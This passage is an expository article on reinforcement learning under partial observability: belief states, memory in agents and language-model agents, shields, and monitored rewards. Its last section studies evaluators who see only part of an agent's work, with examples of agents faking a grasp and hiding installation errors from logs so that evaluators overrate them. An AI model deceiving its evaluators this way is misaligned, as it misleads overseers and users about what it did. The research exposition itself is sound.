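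| Growls heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, right | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, left, left | 0.995 | +9.4 |

An agent that is 85% sure which door is safe should keep listening, because opening a door has a positive expected reward only above 91%. Even two agreeing growls aren't enough for the best policy. If opening a door ends the episode and there is no discounting, an agent that waits until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other gets an average total reward of 4.0, including the penalties for listening. Waiting for a lead of three raises the average to 5.2, but waiting for a lead of four lowers it to 4.2. A memoryless agent can't carry out any of these policies, because it can't distinguish its first growl from its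 third. Once it has started listening, the best it can do is act on a single growl, for an average of −7.5.

The belief also compresses the history. There are more than a million possible sequences of 20 growls, but they lead to only 21 different beliefs, because the belief depends only on the difference between the two counts. The agent can therefore forget the sequence and treat beliefs as the states of an ordinary Markov decision process. The best policy for that process is also the best one for the original problem.

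### Why planning and learning are hard

This conversion is difficult to use because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) cite a 1999 proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that computing the best policy is undecidable in general. When there is no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can do it for every POMDP, even with a complete and correct model. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, an algorithm exists, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that the problem is PSPACE-complete, and every known method can take exponential time. Finding a policy that is certain to reach a goal and avoid a set of bad states is also decidable, but the worst-case time provably grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

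These results are about the hardest cases. Some problems are easier, such as the tiger problem, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic to solve. The results also assume that the model is known, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to learn from experience.

Hidden states can make learning much slower, as a change to the combination lock shows. In the original lock with 20 positions, a wrong choice ended the episode, so an agent that remembered its mistakes needed at most 21 episodes. Suppose instead that a wrong choice jams the lock, but the agent sees no difference and can keep choosing. Each failed episode now rules out only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences. Even an agent that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 episodes on average. A bonus for new states can't help, because the agent can't see when it is in one.

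Very imperfect observations are enough to make this problem manageable. Suppose a lamp is lit 60% of the time while the lock still works and 40% of the time after it has jammed. The agent can try one button in the first position 200 times. It should see the lamp lit about 120 times if the button is correct and about 80 times if it isn't. It can then settle on a button for that position and move on to the second. After 4,000 episodes, it has about a 95% chance of knowing the whole sequence.

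Theorists call observations of this kind weakly revealing, which roughly means that different mixtures of hidden states lead to measurably different observations. Qinghua Liu and co-workers proved in 2022 that when observations are weakly revealing, the number of episodes needed to learn a nearly optimal policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and its number of steps. Learning is also manageable if the last few observations and actions always determine the state, since the agent can then treat that short history as the state.

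### Giving the agent a memory

The simplest form of memory is a short history of recent observations. DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games, received the last four screens as its input. This let it detect which way a ball was moving, which a single screen doesn't show. The method, called frame stacking, fails when the agent needs information from an earlier screen.

A recurrent neural network has no fixed limit on how many past observations it can draw on. It keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it after every observation, much as an agent updates a belief. Training determines what the numbers represent. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, instead stores a history of observations up to a maximum length and can refer back to any of them.

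*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) compares stacking with recurrent memory in agents that first train without rewards and then have to perform a new task at once. In one test, simulated walking robots lost a fifth of their observations at random. In another, random noise distorted every observation. The paper reports that agents with a recurrent network that processed the last 32 steps performed better than agents without memory. The agents without memory tended to mistake one state for another, so they predicted the wrong outcomes and chose worse actions.

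Designers can also build the belief into the agent explicitly. If they know the transition and observation probabilities, the agent can calculate its belief with the update rule and use it as an input. If they don't, the agent can learn a model that predicts its next observation and use the model's internal memory as an approximate belief. This trains the memory even when rewards are rare, because every step provides an observation to predict.

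Toro Icarte and colleagues used prediction in this way to learn a memory that people can read. In one of their test environments, three rooms open onto a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and the agent earns 1 for eating it. The agent can see only the room it is in, so from the hallway it can't see whether there is a cookie or where it is. Their memory is a reward machine, a diagram with a small number of stages and rules for moving between them:

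1. There is no cookie. Pressing the button leads to stage 2.
2. There is a cookie in the green or the blue room. Looking into either room settles which one, and leads to stage 3 or 4.
3. The cookie is in the green room. Eating it leads back to stage 1.
4. The cookie is in the blue room. Eating it leads back to stage 1.

An agent needs to know only its stage and its present observation. The method searches for the machine that best predicts the next observation. The smallest machine that predicts the rewards correctly would have a single stage, give a reward of 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie, and store nothing about the past. On three tasks of this kind, the method did significantly better than the standard algorithms A3C, PPO and ACER, which used recurrent networks as memory. However, its designers had to supply detectors for the relevant events, such as "there is a cookie in this room",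 whereas a recurrent network has to learn for itself which parts of a picture matter.

### Ruling out unsafe actions

A belief can also make exploration safer. The shields that Carr and colleagues study block an action unless it is safe in every state the agent could be in. After every step, a shield works out which states remain possible using only a list of possible transitions and observations, without the probabilities of those states. The agent explores freely among the permitted actions. If the list is correct, the agent never enters a forbidden state, even early in training, when it acts almost at random.

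Shields can also speed up learning when rewards are sparse. Carr and colleagues describe an environment with three regions: one is a dead end, one is risky and one always leads to the goal. An agent that chooses at random enters the good region in only a third of episodes, while a shield can send it there every time. Telling the agent which states are possible also helped it learn, but less than the shield did, and it didn't prevent unsafe actions.

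A shield that guarantees safety must block a dangerous action however unlikely the danger is. In the tiger problem, three growls on the left make it 99.5% likely that the tiger is there, but it could still be behind the right door. A shield against meeting the tiger would therefore block both doors forever, and the agent would keep listening and losing reward each time. Carr and colleagues suggest gradually switching off an overly cautious shield once the agent has learned from it, but this gives up the guarantee.

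### Remembering and assigning credit

An agent with a long memory may still fail to learn which of its past actions mattered. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) used a pair of mazes to test these two abilities separately in transformers and LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network.

In the Passive T-Maze, a sign at the start shows which of two goals at the end of a long corridor is correct. The agent loses a little reward whenever it falls behind on its way down the corridor, so it gets immediate feedback on walking, and the only difficulty is remembering the sign. The correct turn earns a reward of 1. An agent that forgets the sign has to guess, and averages 0.5 if it makes no other mistakes.

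In the Active T-Maze, the sign is one step to the left of the start. Going left carries no penalty, but it has no benefit until the agent makes its final turn, perhaps hundreds of steps later. The agent therefore has to remember the sign and learn that its first step was worthwhile.

The transformers solved the passive version at every length tested, from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTMs began to fail at 250 steps, where they scored below the 0.5 that an agent can get by guessing. In the active version, both failed at 250 steps. The transformers did better than the LSTMs at lengths of about 100, and adding layers helped only up to roughly that length.

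Ni and colleagues conclude that transformers improve memory but not long-term credit assignment. They argue that exploration wasn't the problem in the active maze, because the agents reached the end of the corridor. But some of the failure may still come from exploration. Going left helps only if the agent already uses the sign when it turns, and it can learn to use the sign only in episodes in which it went left. An agent that stops going left too early won't get the experience it needs. Still, the comparison shows that an agent whose memory is long enough for the task may fail to learn it.

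The transformers' advantage in memory was also smaller outside this maze. In a similar task with pictures, where the agent had to remember a color, transformers succeeded only slightly more often than LSTMs at long delays, and not much more often than guessing. On simulated robots that needed only a few steps of memory, transformers usually learned more slowly than LSTMs. These were small networks trained from scratch, so we can infer little from the results about how far back a large language model can assign credit.

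### Memory in language-model agents

A language model's memory during a task is its context, the text it can process at once. If a session outgrows the context, the surrounding software has to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. The model then acts on what it infers about the hidden state from this shortened history, which may differ from what it would have inferred from the full history.

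Storing firm conclusions can make this worse. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent whose requests to an online service repeatedly time out. The agent stores the conclusion that the service has failed, although the service may only be limiting requests temporarily. It then avoids the service in later sessions, so it never makes the observation that would correct the error. This is like rounding a belief of 0.85 up to 1 in the tiger problem and opening a door.

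Their system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions, each with its own probability. When a new observation supports a conclusion with strength Δ (delta), its probability rises from p to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

For example, if p is 0.5 and Δ is 0.4, the probability rises to 0.7, and a second observation of the same strength raises it to 0.82. It can't exceed 0.99, and it drops to 0.25 if an observation supports a competing conclusion. The model receives all the stored conclusions with their probabilities, so it has a reason to try the service again. Liao and colleagues report that this method had the best average results among the memory systems they compared, on questions about long conversations and on simulated household tasks. The stored numbers are not a true belief state, because the probabilities of competing conclusions don't have to add up to 1, and the model itself estimates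 the strength of each piece of evidence.

*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to write better summaries. At each step, the method asks the model to say, using only its current summary, what progress it has made and what information it still needs, then measures the entropy of the answer. Low entropy suggests that the summary leaves little doubt about the state of the task. Entropy generally fell during successful attempts, and larger falls were associated with higher accuracy (a correlation of about 0.68). The method therefore adds a reward for low entropy to the reward for a correct final answer.

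The researchers tested it on questions whose answers are scattered through long texts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models with 14 billion parameters:

| Length of the text in tokens | 7,000 | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context, no summaries | 60.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | no result |
| Summaries, trained on final answers only | 80.5 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
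| Summaries, trained with the entropy reward | 82.2 | 82.5 | 80.7 | 76.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from learning to summarize at all. The scores in the first two rows are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the test had only 128 questions. A score of 80% on such a test has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The entropy reward improved the score in 19 of 20 comparisons across two model sizes, so it probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

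It is also a shaping reward, and an agent could exploit it by writing summaries that state guesses as facts. Such a summary may produce a more confident answer than one that includes the uncertainty. BeliefMem is designed to prevent this error. The reward for correct final answers discourages such summaries, but only on tasks where someone can check the answer.

Summaries don't always work better than the full text. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on records of agents doing tasks such as browsing websites, editing code and playing games. Many of the systems did worse than giving the model the whole record, which averaged 57,000 tokens. The researchers attribute this to compression and to retrieval that looks for passages similar to the question. In the test by Liu and colleagues, most of the text is irrelevant to the question, so a good summary loses little.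 An agent's record is much denser, and a file name or error code that looks unimportant at one step may be essential 50 steps later. The records are difficult even for strong models such as GPT 5.2, released by OpenAI in 2025, which answered 72% of the questions correctly.

Better memory also can't help an agent that doesn't act on what it already represents. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three language models in a 25-cell grid with obstacles. The agent saw only the four neighboring cells, but the prompt included a record of every cell it had seen. The weakest model, with 7 billion parameters, reached the goal on 13% of the maps. It went back and forth between the same positions at least once on 81% of the maps.

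Researchers trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to identify from a model's internal activity which move was best given the known part of the map. Depending on the model, the probe was right and the model's own choice wrong in 34% to 58% of situations, while the reverse happened in less than 2%. In a simulated online shop, the probe alone was right in 40% to 44% of situations and the model alone in 8% to 13%.

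These numbers alone don't prove that the models know the best action and ignore it. The probe learned from examples labeled with the best moves, while the models received no training on the task, so the probe might combine pieces of information that the models never combine themselves. Changing the models' internal activity gave stronger evidence. Pushing it in the direction the probe uses had little consistent effect. But the researchers also measured how the activity naturally changes when one action becomes better than another, and pushing it in that direction made the models more likely to choose the better action. In the shop, this raised the average reward of a 32-billion-parameter model from 0.36 to 0.45. At least some of the useful information was therefore present in a form that could affect the models' behavior but normally didn't. An agent that walks in circles may remember where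 it has been but still choose its next action badly.

### When seeing less helps

For a single agent that reasons perfectly, extra information cannot lower the expected reward, because the agent can ignore it. This does not hold when several agents learn at the same time and respond to one another.

Barfuss and Mann simulated two agents that repeatedly play one of two games, chosen at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets more reward by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would get more if both cooperated. In the Stag Hunt, an agent does best by cooperating if the other cooperates. When both agents could see which game they were playing, they learned to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When their observations were equally noisy and the noise was strong enough, they could learn to cooperate in both games, which raised their average reward from about 2 to 5. An agent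 that can't tell the games apart can't defect in only one of them, and if it defected in both, it would lose the benefits of cooperation in the Stag Hunt. Mutual defection also remained possible, depending on the agents' initial policies.

The benefit disappeared when only one agent's observations were noisy. With enough noise, that agent learned to cooperate in both games, while the well-informed agent defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earned more than 5 at its expense.

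## When the agent cannot see its reward

A partially observable Markov decision process hides part of the state, but the agent still receives every reward. In other problems, the agent can see the state but not the reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) gives the example of a robot that waters houseplants. The robot gets feedback only if its owner is at home or the plant has a moisture sensor, but overwatering a plant is bad even when the robot gets no feedback.

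### The environment and its monitor

The monitored Markov decision process, a model from 2024, divides such a problem into two processes. The environment is an ordinary Markov decision process. The monitor determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward, and it has its own states (such as a sensor being on or off), actions (such as asking the owner for feedback) and rewards, which are often negative because monitoring costs something. At each step:

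1. The agent sees the states of both processes and chooses an action for each.
2. The environment produces a reward, rᴱ.
3. The monitor produces its own reward, rᴹ, which the agent always sees.
4. The monitor also gives the agent a signal r̂ᴱ about the environment's reward. The signal is either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved".

The agent must maximize the expected value of Σ γᵗ⁻¹(rᴱ + rᴹ), but it sees r̂ᴱ instead of rᴱ. Switching the monitor off therefore hides a penalty without removing it. Researchers in this field call r̂ᴱ a "proxy reward", but they usually assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning that any number it shows equals rᴱ.

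### A button that reveals the reward

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the problem with a corridor. The agent starts in the second cell from the left. The leftmost cell contains a small coin, and the rightmost contains a large one. The agent can push a button to turn monitoring on. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but receives −1 at every step. While it is off, the agent sees ⊥ instead of its rewards.

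Suppose that the corridor has six cells, the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, γ is 0.99, and the agent can push the button as it sets off. The returns are then:

| Route | From the coin | From the monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coin, monitoring off | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Small coin, monitoring on | 0.10 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Large coin, monitoring off | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Large coin, monitoring on | 0.97 | −3.94 | −2.97 |

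The best policy is to collect the large coin with monitoring off. The agent still earns the reward without seeing it. But if it never turns monitoring on, it can't find out what either coin is worth. During training, it has to push the button to turn monitoring on, remember the rewards it sees, and then learn to collect the large coin without monitoring.

### Why an unobserved reward is not a zero

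Q-learning needs a numeric reward at every step, but replacing ⊥ with zero can make it learn the worse action. Suppose two passages lead to the same goal, a monitored one with a penalty of −1 and an unmonitored one with a penalty of −10. The learner records −1 for the monitored passage and 0 for the unmonitored one, so it learns to take the unmonitored passage.

Recording unobserved rewards as zero also hides good results. In one of Mohammedalamen and Bowling's tests, the agent earned 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one, and could see its reward at any step in exchange for a 0.2 deduction. Watering a dry plant then appears to be worth 0.8 with monitoring and 0 without it, though the true values are 0.8 and 1. The trained agent asked for monitoring continuously. This explains why it asked while watering, but not why it also asked while moving between plants, when it had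 nothing to gain.

Another agent skipped the update whenever it could not see the reward, so it could learn the value of watering only from monitored steps. It ended up asking for monitoring whenever it watered a plant.

A better method is to estimate the missing rewards with a reward model. In a small environment, this can be a table of the average reward the agent has seen for each environment state and action. When the monitor shows ⊥, the agent uses the table's average instead. The table ignores the monitor's state, so if the agent has seen a −10 under monitoring, the same action in the same environment state counts as −10 without monitoring. In the plant test, where the reward model was a neural network, the agent quickly stopped asking for monitoring and earned close to the best possible return.

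Q-learning with such a table provably converges to an optimal policy if the monitor is truthful, every reward is visible in some circumstances, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state it can reach. The last condition is hard to meet efficiently.

### Why optimistic exploration fails

Many exploration methods give untried actions high value estimates, so that the agent tries another action when a reward is lower than expected. Suppose the agent in the corridor first guesses that both coins are worth 1. The small coin is closer, so from the starting position it appears to be worth 1 and the large coin 0.97. If rewards are visible, the agent collects the small coin, sees 0.1, and goes to the large coin next time. If monitoring is off, it sees ⊥, its guess stays at 1, and it collects the small coin in every later episode. It has no incentive to push the button, because it knows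 that monitoring reduces its reward and it already expects the highest possible reward from the coin.

Unlike with sparse rewards, giving the agent more frequent rewards doesn't necessarily help. Parisi and colleagues consider a version of the corridor in which every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

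A novelty bonus can also fail. If it depends on how often the agent has tried an action, it may shrink to nothing before the agent has seen the reward. If it depends on how often the agent has seen the reward, it never shrinks for an action whose reward is always hidden, so the agent may retry that action forever.

### Exploring without relying on the reward

Parisi and colleagues avoid these problems by separating exploration from the estimates of reward. At each step t, their algorithm finds the state-action pair that the agent has tried least often and divides log t by the number of times the agent has tried it. If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for that pair. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, the agent does not explore at step 1,000 if it has tried every pair at least 7 times. At step 1,000,000, it needs to have tried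 each pair only 14 times, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time.

The agent learns a separate set of estimates for how to reach each combination, using an artificial reward of 1 for reaching it. The agent can always observe this reward, whatever the monitor does. The states include the state of the monitor, so the combinations to try include pushing the button and collecting each coin with monitoring on. The agent tries these even though monitoring carries a penalty.

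The researchers tested the algorithm in small environments with coins worth 0.1 and 1. Some also contained hazards, and in one a river current pushed the agent back. They used five monitors:

- One hid half of the positive and negative rewards at random.
- One revealed a reward whenever the agent paid 0.2.
- One had a button, as in the corridor.
- One offered several experts, only one of whom was available at each step.
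- One required a correct sequence of costly actions, and a wrong action reset the progress, much like a combination lock.

They compared the algorithm with five other exploration methods over 100 runs. When all rewards were visible and actions had predictable results, pure optimism worked best, as expected. But randomly hiding half of the non-zero rewards was enough to make it settle on worse policies. Directed exploration was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting.

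The method needs a lot of memory. A grid of 36 cells with five actions has 180 combinations of cell and action, so the agent needs 180 × 180 = 32,400 estimates to find its way, not counting the monitor's states. The researchers suggest replacing these tables with a neural network but didn't test this.

### Rewards that can never be known

Directed exploration assumes that every reward is visible under some conditions. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues argue that this assumption is too strict for real tasks, where some rewards may stay hidden however much the agent explores, because sensors don't cover every area or supervisors are never available in the evening.

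One proposal is that the agent should assume the worst about rewards it can never observe. For example, going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never observe which. After enough attempts, it stops going left and takes the gold. This policy is called minimax-optimal because it has the best return in the worst case consistent with everything the agent can observe.

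Like a safety shield, this rule does not account for how likely the worst case is. If the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10, going left has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of treasure is above 92%. The minimax-optimal agent would still take the gold if that chance were 99%.

Pessimism can also stop an agent from looking for rewards that it could observe. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, the agent assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. In "observe" episodes, it ignores the task and receives a bonus for trying actions whose rewards it hasn't seen. After n unsuccessful attempts to see a reward, the main part of this bonus is

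1 − e^(−β/n)

With β = 3, the highest plausible chance that the next attempt will reveal the reward is 26% after 10 failed attempts and 3% after 100. If the true chance were 26%, ten failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Observe episodes also become rarer as training goes on, so the agent spends less time looking for rewards that may never be visible.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first upper bound on how many steps an algorithm needs to learn a nearly minimax-optimal policy when it cannot always see its reward. The bound grows polynomially with the size of the problem and in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of observing a reward. If ρ falls from 100% to 5%, the bound is 20 times higher. The researchers use a simpler problem to show that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

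The test grid contained gold, treasure, a snake, and several cells with a penalty of −10 that the monitor never revealed. A button turned on monitoring, which reduced the reward by 0.2 per step. Over 30 runs, the new algorithm learned to collect the treasure and avoid the hidden penalties, even when monitoring revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. It needed about 30% fewer steps when it was given the monitor's rules in advance. Directed exploration kept visiting the cells with hidden penalties because its reward model started with random values for those cells and never received data to correct them.

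This test favors pessimism because the hidden cells had the worst possible reward. Kazemipour and colleagues note that directed exploration would eventually learn to avoid those cells if its initial guesses were pessimistic. The 48 combinations of environment and monitor from the earlier work provide better evidence that the new algorithm explores more efficiently, because every reward in them is visible under some conditions. The new algorithm did better than directed exploration on 43 of them and about equally well on the other five. However, the researchers tuned its settings by hand for each environment, which could be difficult in a larger task.

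### When a neural network fills the gaps

Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant-watering task has only 100 grid cells and eight plants, but more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many for a table. They therefore used neural networks for both the reward model and Q-learning. A neural network can generalize from observed rewards to similar situations where the reward is hidden.

This worked well when the monitor covered only the left half of the room. The agent could not confirm that plants on the right needed water too, so no agent could be certain of the right solution. The reward model nevertheless gave plants on both sides similar values, and the agent watered them all. The model's average squared error on unobserved rewards was 1.004 times its error on observed ones, so it was about equally accurate on both sides.

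They then added four cacti to the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus earned −1, but the agent never saw this penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although the two looked different in its observations. The error ratio rose above two billion. It was that large mainly because the error on observed rewards was almost zero. If the model predicts +1 for watering a cactus, its squared error is only 4.

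In another test, the agent could observe the results of watering ordinary plants and cacti, but the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar plants. To make the agent more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models agreed on familiar plants but could disagree on unfamiliar ones. Each optimization step sampled ten of the models and improved the policy's average result under the five where it did worst, or its result under the single worst.

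In a preprint with the same title, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) also report a policy that used the average of all ten models. The table shows how often each policy watered per episode, for ordinary plants and for the type of unfamiliar plant that the original policy watered most:

| | Ordinary plants, monitored half | Ordinary plants, unmonitored half | Unfamiliar plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 3.28 | 4.13 | 4.01 |
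| Average of ten models | 4.78 | 5.45 | 1.23 |
| Worst five of ten | 4.27 | 4.83 | 0.82 |
| Worst one of ten | 4.22 | 4.77 | 0.75 |

Most of the reduction for the unfamiliar plant came with averaging ten models, before any deliberate pessimism. That reduction is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the single-model policy runs from 0.81 to 8.02. The table also measures only caution, and watering an unfamiliar plant less often is an improvement only if the plant doesn't need the water.

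The preprint reports that the agent that could request monitoring at a penalty began to perform worse after about 6 million steps and started requesting monitoring again. The researchers suspect plasticity loss, in which a neural network becomes less able to learn as training continues, but they call the evidence preliminary.

The plant-watering grid goes well beyond the earlier tables, but it is still a simple simulation with six basic actions. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave real-world applications and continuous actions, such as setting a motor's force, to future work. They also leave open what happens when the monitor sometimes shows the wrong reward.

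## When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

When a monitor hides a reward, the agent gets no number, whereas an evaluator who sees only part of the agent's work still gives one that may be wrong. In this case the agent can see everything it needs, but the person or program scoring it can't.

In an early experiment with human feedback, evaluators compared short video clips of an agent's behavior. In one task, a simulated robot had to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

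A year earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had warned about "partially observed goals". In its example, a robot is meant to clean an office but is rewarded according to how many messes it sees, so it can do well by closing its eyes. The reward comes from the robot's own camera, with no separate evaluator. In principle, basing the reward on the robot's belief state would remove the incentive, because a robot that had seen ten messes would still expect them to be there after it closed its eyes. The paper notes that such reward functions often involve complicated long-term dependencies and are too hard to use in practice. A human evaluator adds a further difficulty, because the reward then depends on the evaluator's beliefs instead of the robot's.

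### Apparent return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of this problem. The agent sees the full state. The evaluator sees only some observations o, such as a log of the agent's commands, and forms a belief B about what happened, which gives a probability to each possible sequence of states. The evaluator then compares attempts using the Bradley–Terry formula, but with expected returns under this belief instead of the true returns. If G(s) is the true return of a sequence s, the return that the evaluator attributes to it is

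G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

The sum runs over all sequences s′ that the evaluator considers possible after seeing o. The apparent return of a policy, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over its rollouts, and its true return, J, is the average of G. An ordinary reward model is fit to the evaluator's preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything that happened. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns G_obs (up to a constant), and training a policy on it maximizes apparent return.

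For example, suppose an agent has to install a program, and the evaluator reads the log afterwards. A successful installation is worth 10 and leaves a clean log. A failure that appears in the log is worth −2. The agent can also suppress the error messages, so that a failure leaves a clean log too. This is worth −5, because the user will go on to rely on a program that isn't there. If the evaluator takes a clean log for a success with probability 0.8, a clean log has an apparent return of

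0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7

A concealed failure therefore scores 7 and a reported failure scores −2. With a gap of 9 points, the evaluator prefers the concealed failure more than 99.9% of the time. If the evaluator assigns probability q to a clean log being a success, concealment scores higher whenever 10q − 5(1 − q) > −2, or q > 0.2. Reporting a failure scores higher only if the evaluator believes that more than four in five clean logs conceal one.

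### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistakes with two quantities. The overestimation error of an attempt is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return falls short. Each is zero when there is no error in that direction. A concealed failure has an overestimation error of 12, while a success with a clean log has an underestimation error of 3, because its true return is 10 and its apparent return is 7.

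They then define two kinds of bad behavior by comparing a policy with a reference policy, normally the one with the highest true return:

- **Deceptive inflation** raises both the average overestimation error and the apparent return.
- **Overjustification** lowers the average underestimation error but also lowers the true return.

An agent that overjustifies sacrifices too much performance to give the evaluator accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition depends on what the agent intends.

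To see both in the installation example, suppose that the installation succeeds half the time and that the agent has to choose in advance how to run it. It can use a plain log, which records only errors, or it can hide errors. It can also write a detailed log that proves a success, but reading this takes the user's time and reduces the value of a success from 10 to 9. The average returns are:

| | True return | Apparent return if q = 0.8 | Apparent return if q = 0.5 |
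|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 4 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Errors hidden | 2.5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Detailed log | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If q is 0.8, training teaches the agent to hide errors. The average overestimation error rises from 0 with the plain log to 6, which is deceptive inflation. If q is 0.5, the agent learns to write detailed logs. The average underestimation error falls from 3.75 to 0, but the true return also falls, so this is overjustification.

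The plain log is the best of the three, but it never has the highest apparent return, because it beats hiding errors only if q is below 0.2 and beats the detailed log only if q is above 0.93. So making the evaluator more or less trusting can't solve the problem. Lang and colleagues give another small example in which no rule for choosing between observations leads to the best policy.

The evaluator could score all three correctly if it knew which policy the agent follows. A clean log always means success and is worth 10 if the agent never hides errors, but if the agent does hide them, it means success only half the time and is worth 2.5 on average. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true return are equal for any evaluator who knows the policy and reasons perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic. The policy also changes during training. At the start, before the agent has learned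 to hide errors, the evaluator would be right to trust every clean log.

### Why at least one of them must appear

By the main theorem, a policy with the highest possible apparent return but not the highest true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This holds relative to any policy that has the highest true return but not the highest apparent return.

The proof starts from a single attempt. At most one of the two errors can be above zero, so the overestimation error minus the underestimation error always equals the apparent return minus the true return. Averaging over a policy's rollouts gives

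E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

where E⁺ and E⁻ are the average overestimation and underestimation errors. The policy that training selects has a higher apparent return than the truly best one and a lower true return, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which is possible only if E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower. A higher E⁺ together with the higher apparent return is deceptive inflation. A lower E⁻ together with the lower true return is overjustification.

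In the table, with q = 0.8, the right-hand side rises from 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 for the plain log to 7 − 2.5 = 4.5 for hidden errors. All of this increase comes from the overestimation error, since the underestimation error is 1.5 in both cases.

The theorem follows mostly from the definitions, so it holds for any belief the evaluator might have, reasonable or not. For the same reason, it doesn't show how often training selects a worse policy or how much worse that policy is. Lang and colleagues also describe cases where the evaluator's mistakes are harmless, because training selects the truly best action even though the evaluator overestimates or underestimates it.

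The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a training process that finds the policy with the highest apparent return, and an evaluator who correctly calculates expected returns from a fixed belief. It also assumes that the state of the environment fully determines what the evaluator sees. Lang and colleagues regard their model of human choice as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also leave out agents that describe their own work to the evaluator, such as an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. This omission matters for language models, which often end a task by summarizing what they did.

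### Experiments with a simulated evaluator

Lang and colleagues tested the theory in two simulated tasks with only a few states each. In the first, the agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that runs on top of them. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator infers that the agent either never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. An open failure carries a penalty of 5 and a hidden one a penalty of 5 + r, where r is the user's extra dislike of hidden errors. If an attempt is worthwhile, the agent scores higher by hiding its errors unless the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/(5 + r), which is 83% for r = 1. When the researchers varied this probability and the penalty, the trained agent changed its behavior exactly where the formula predicted.

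In the second task, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library. The default log doesn't mention NumPy if the installation succeeds, while a verbose log proves the success but annoys the user. The researchers compared standard training with a version that takes the evaluator's view into account, with r = 1:

| Task | Chance that the installation succeeds | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard training | Evaluator's view modeled |
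|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Tries openly | Doesn't try (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Doesn't try | Uses the default log (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Uses the verbose log | Uses the default log (best) |

Standard training produced a suboptimal policy in all four cases. In the second case, trying to install CUDA gives an average true return of −2.5, while stopping after the drivers gives 1. But the suspicious evaluator assumes that an agent that stopped is probably hiding a failure, and values that log at −4.4. The agent tries an installation that will almost certainly fail because the evaluator rates an open failure higher. In the third case, the evaluator is so trusting that the agent does best by not trying to install NumPy at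 all.

The simulated evaluator followed the model's assumptions exactly, so these results confirm the calculations but provide no evidence about how real people interpret a log.

### Modeling what the evaluator can see

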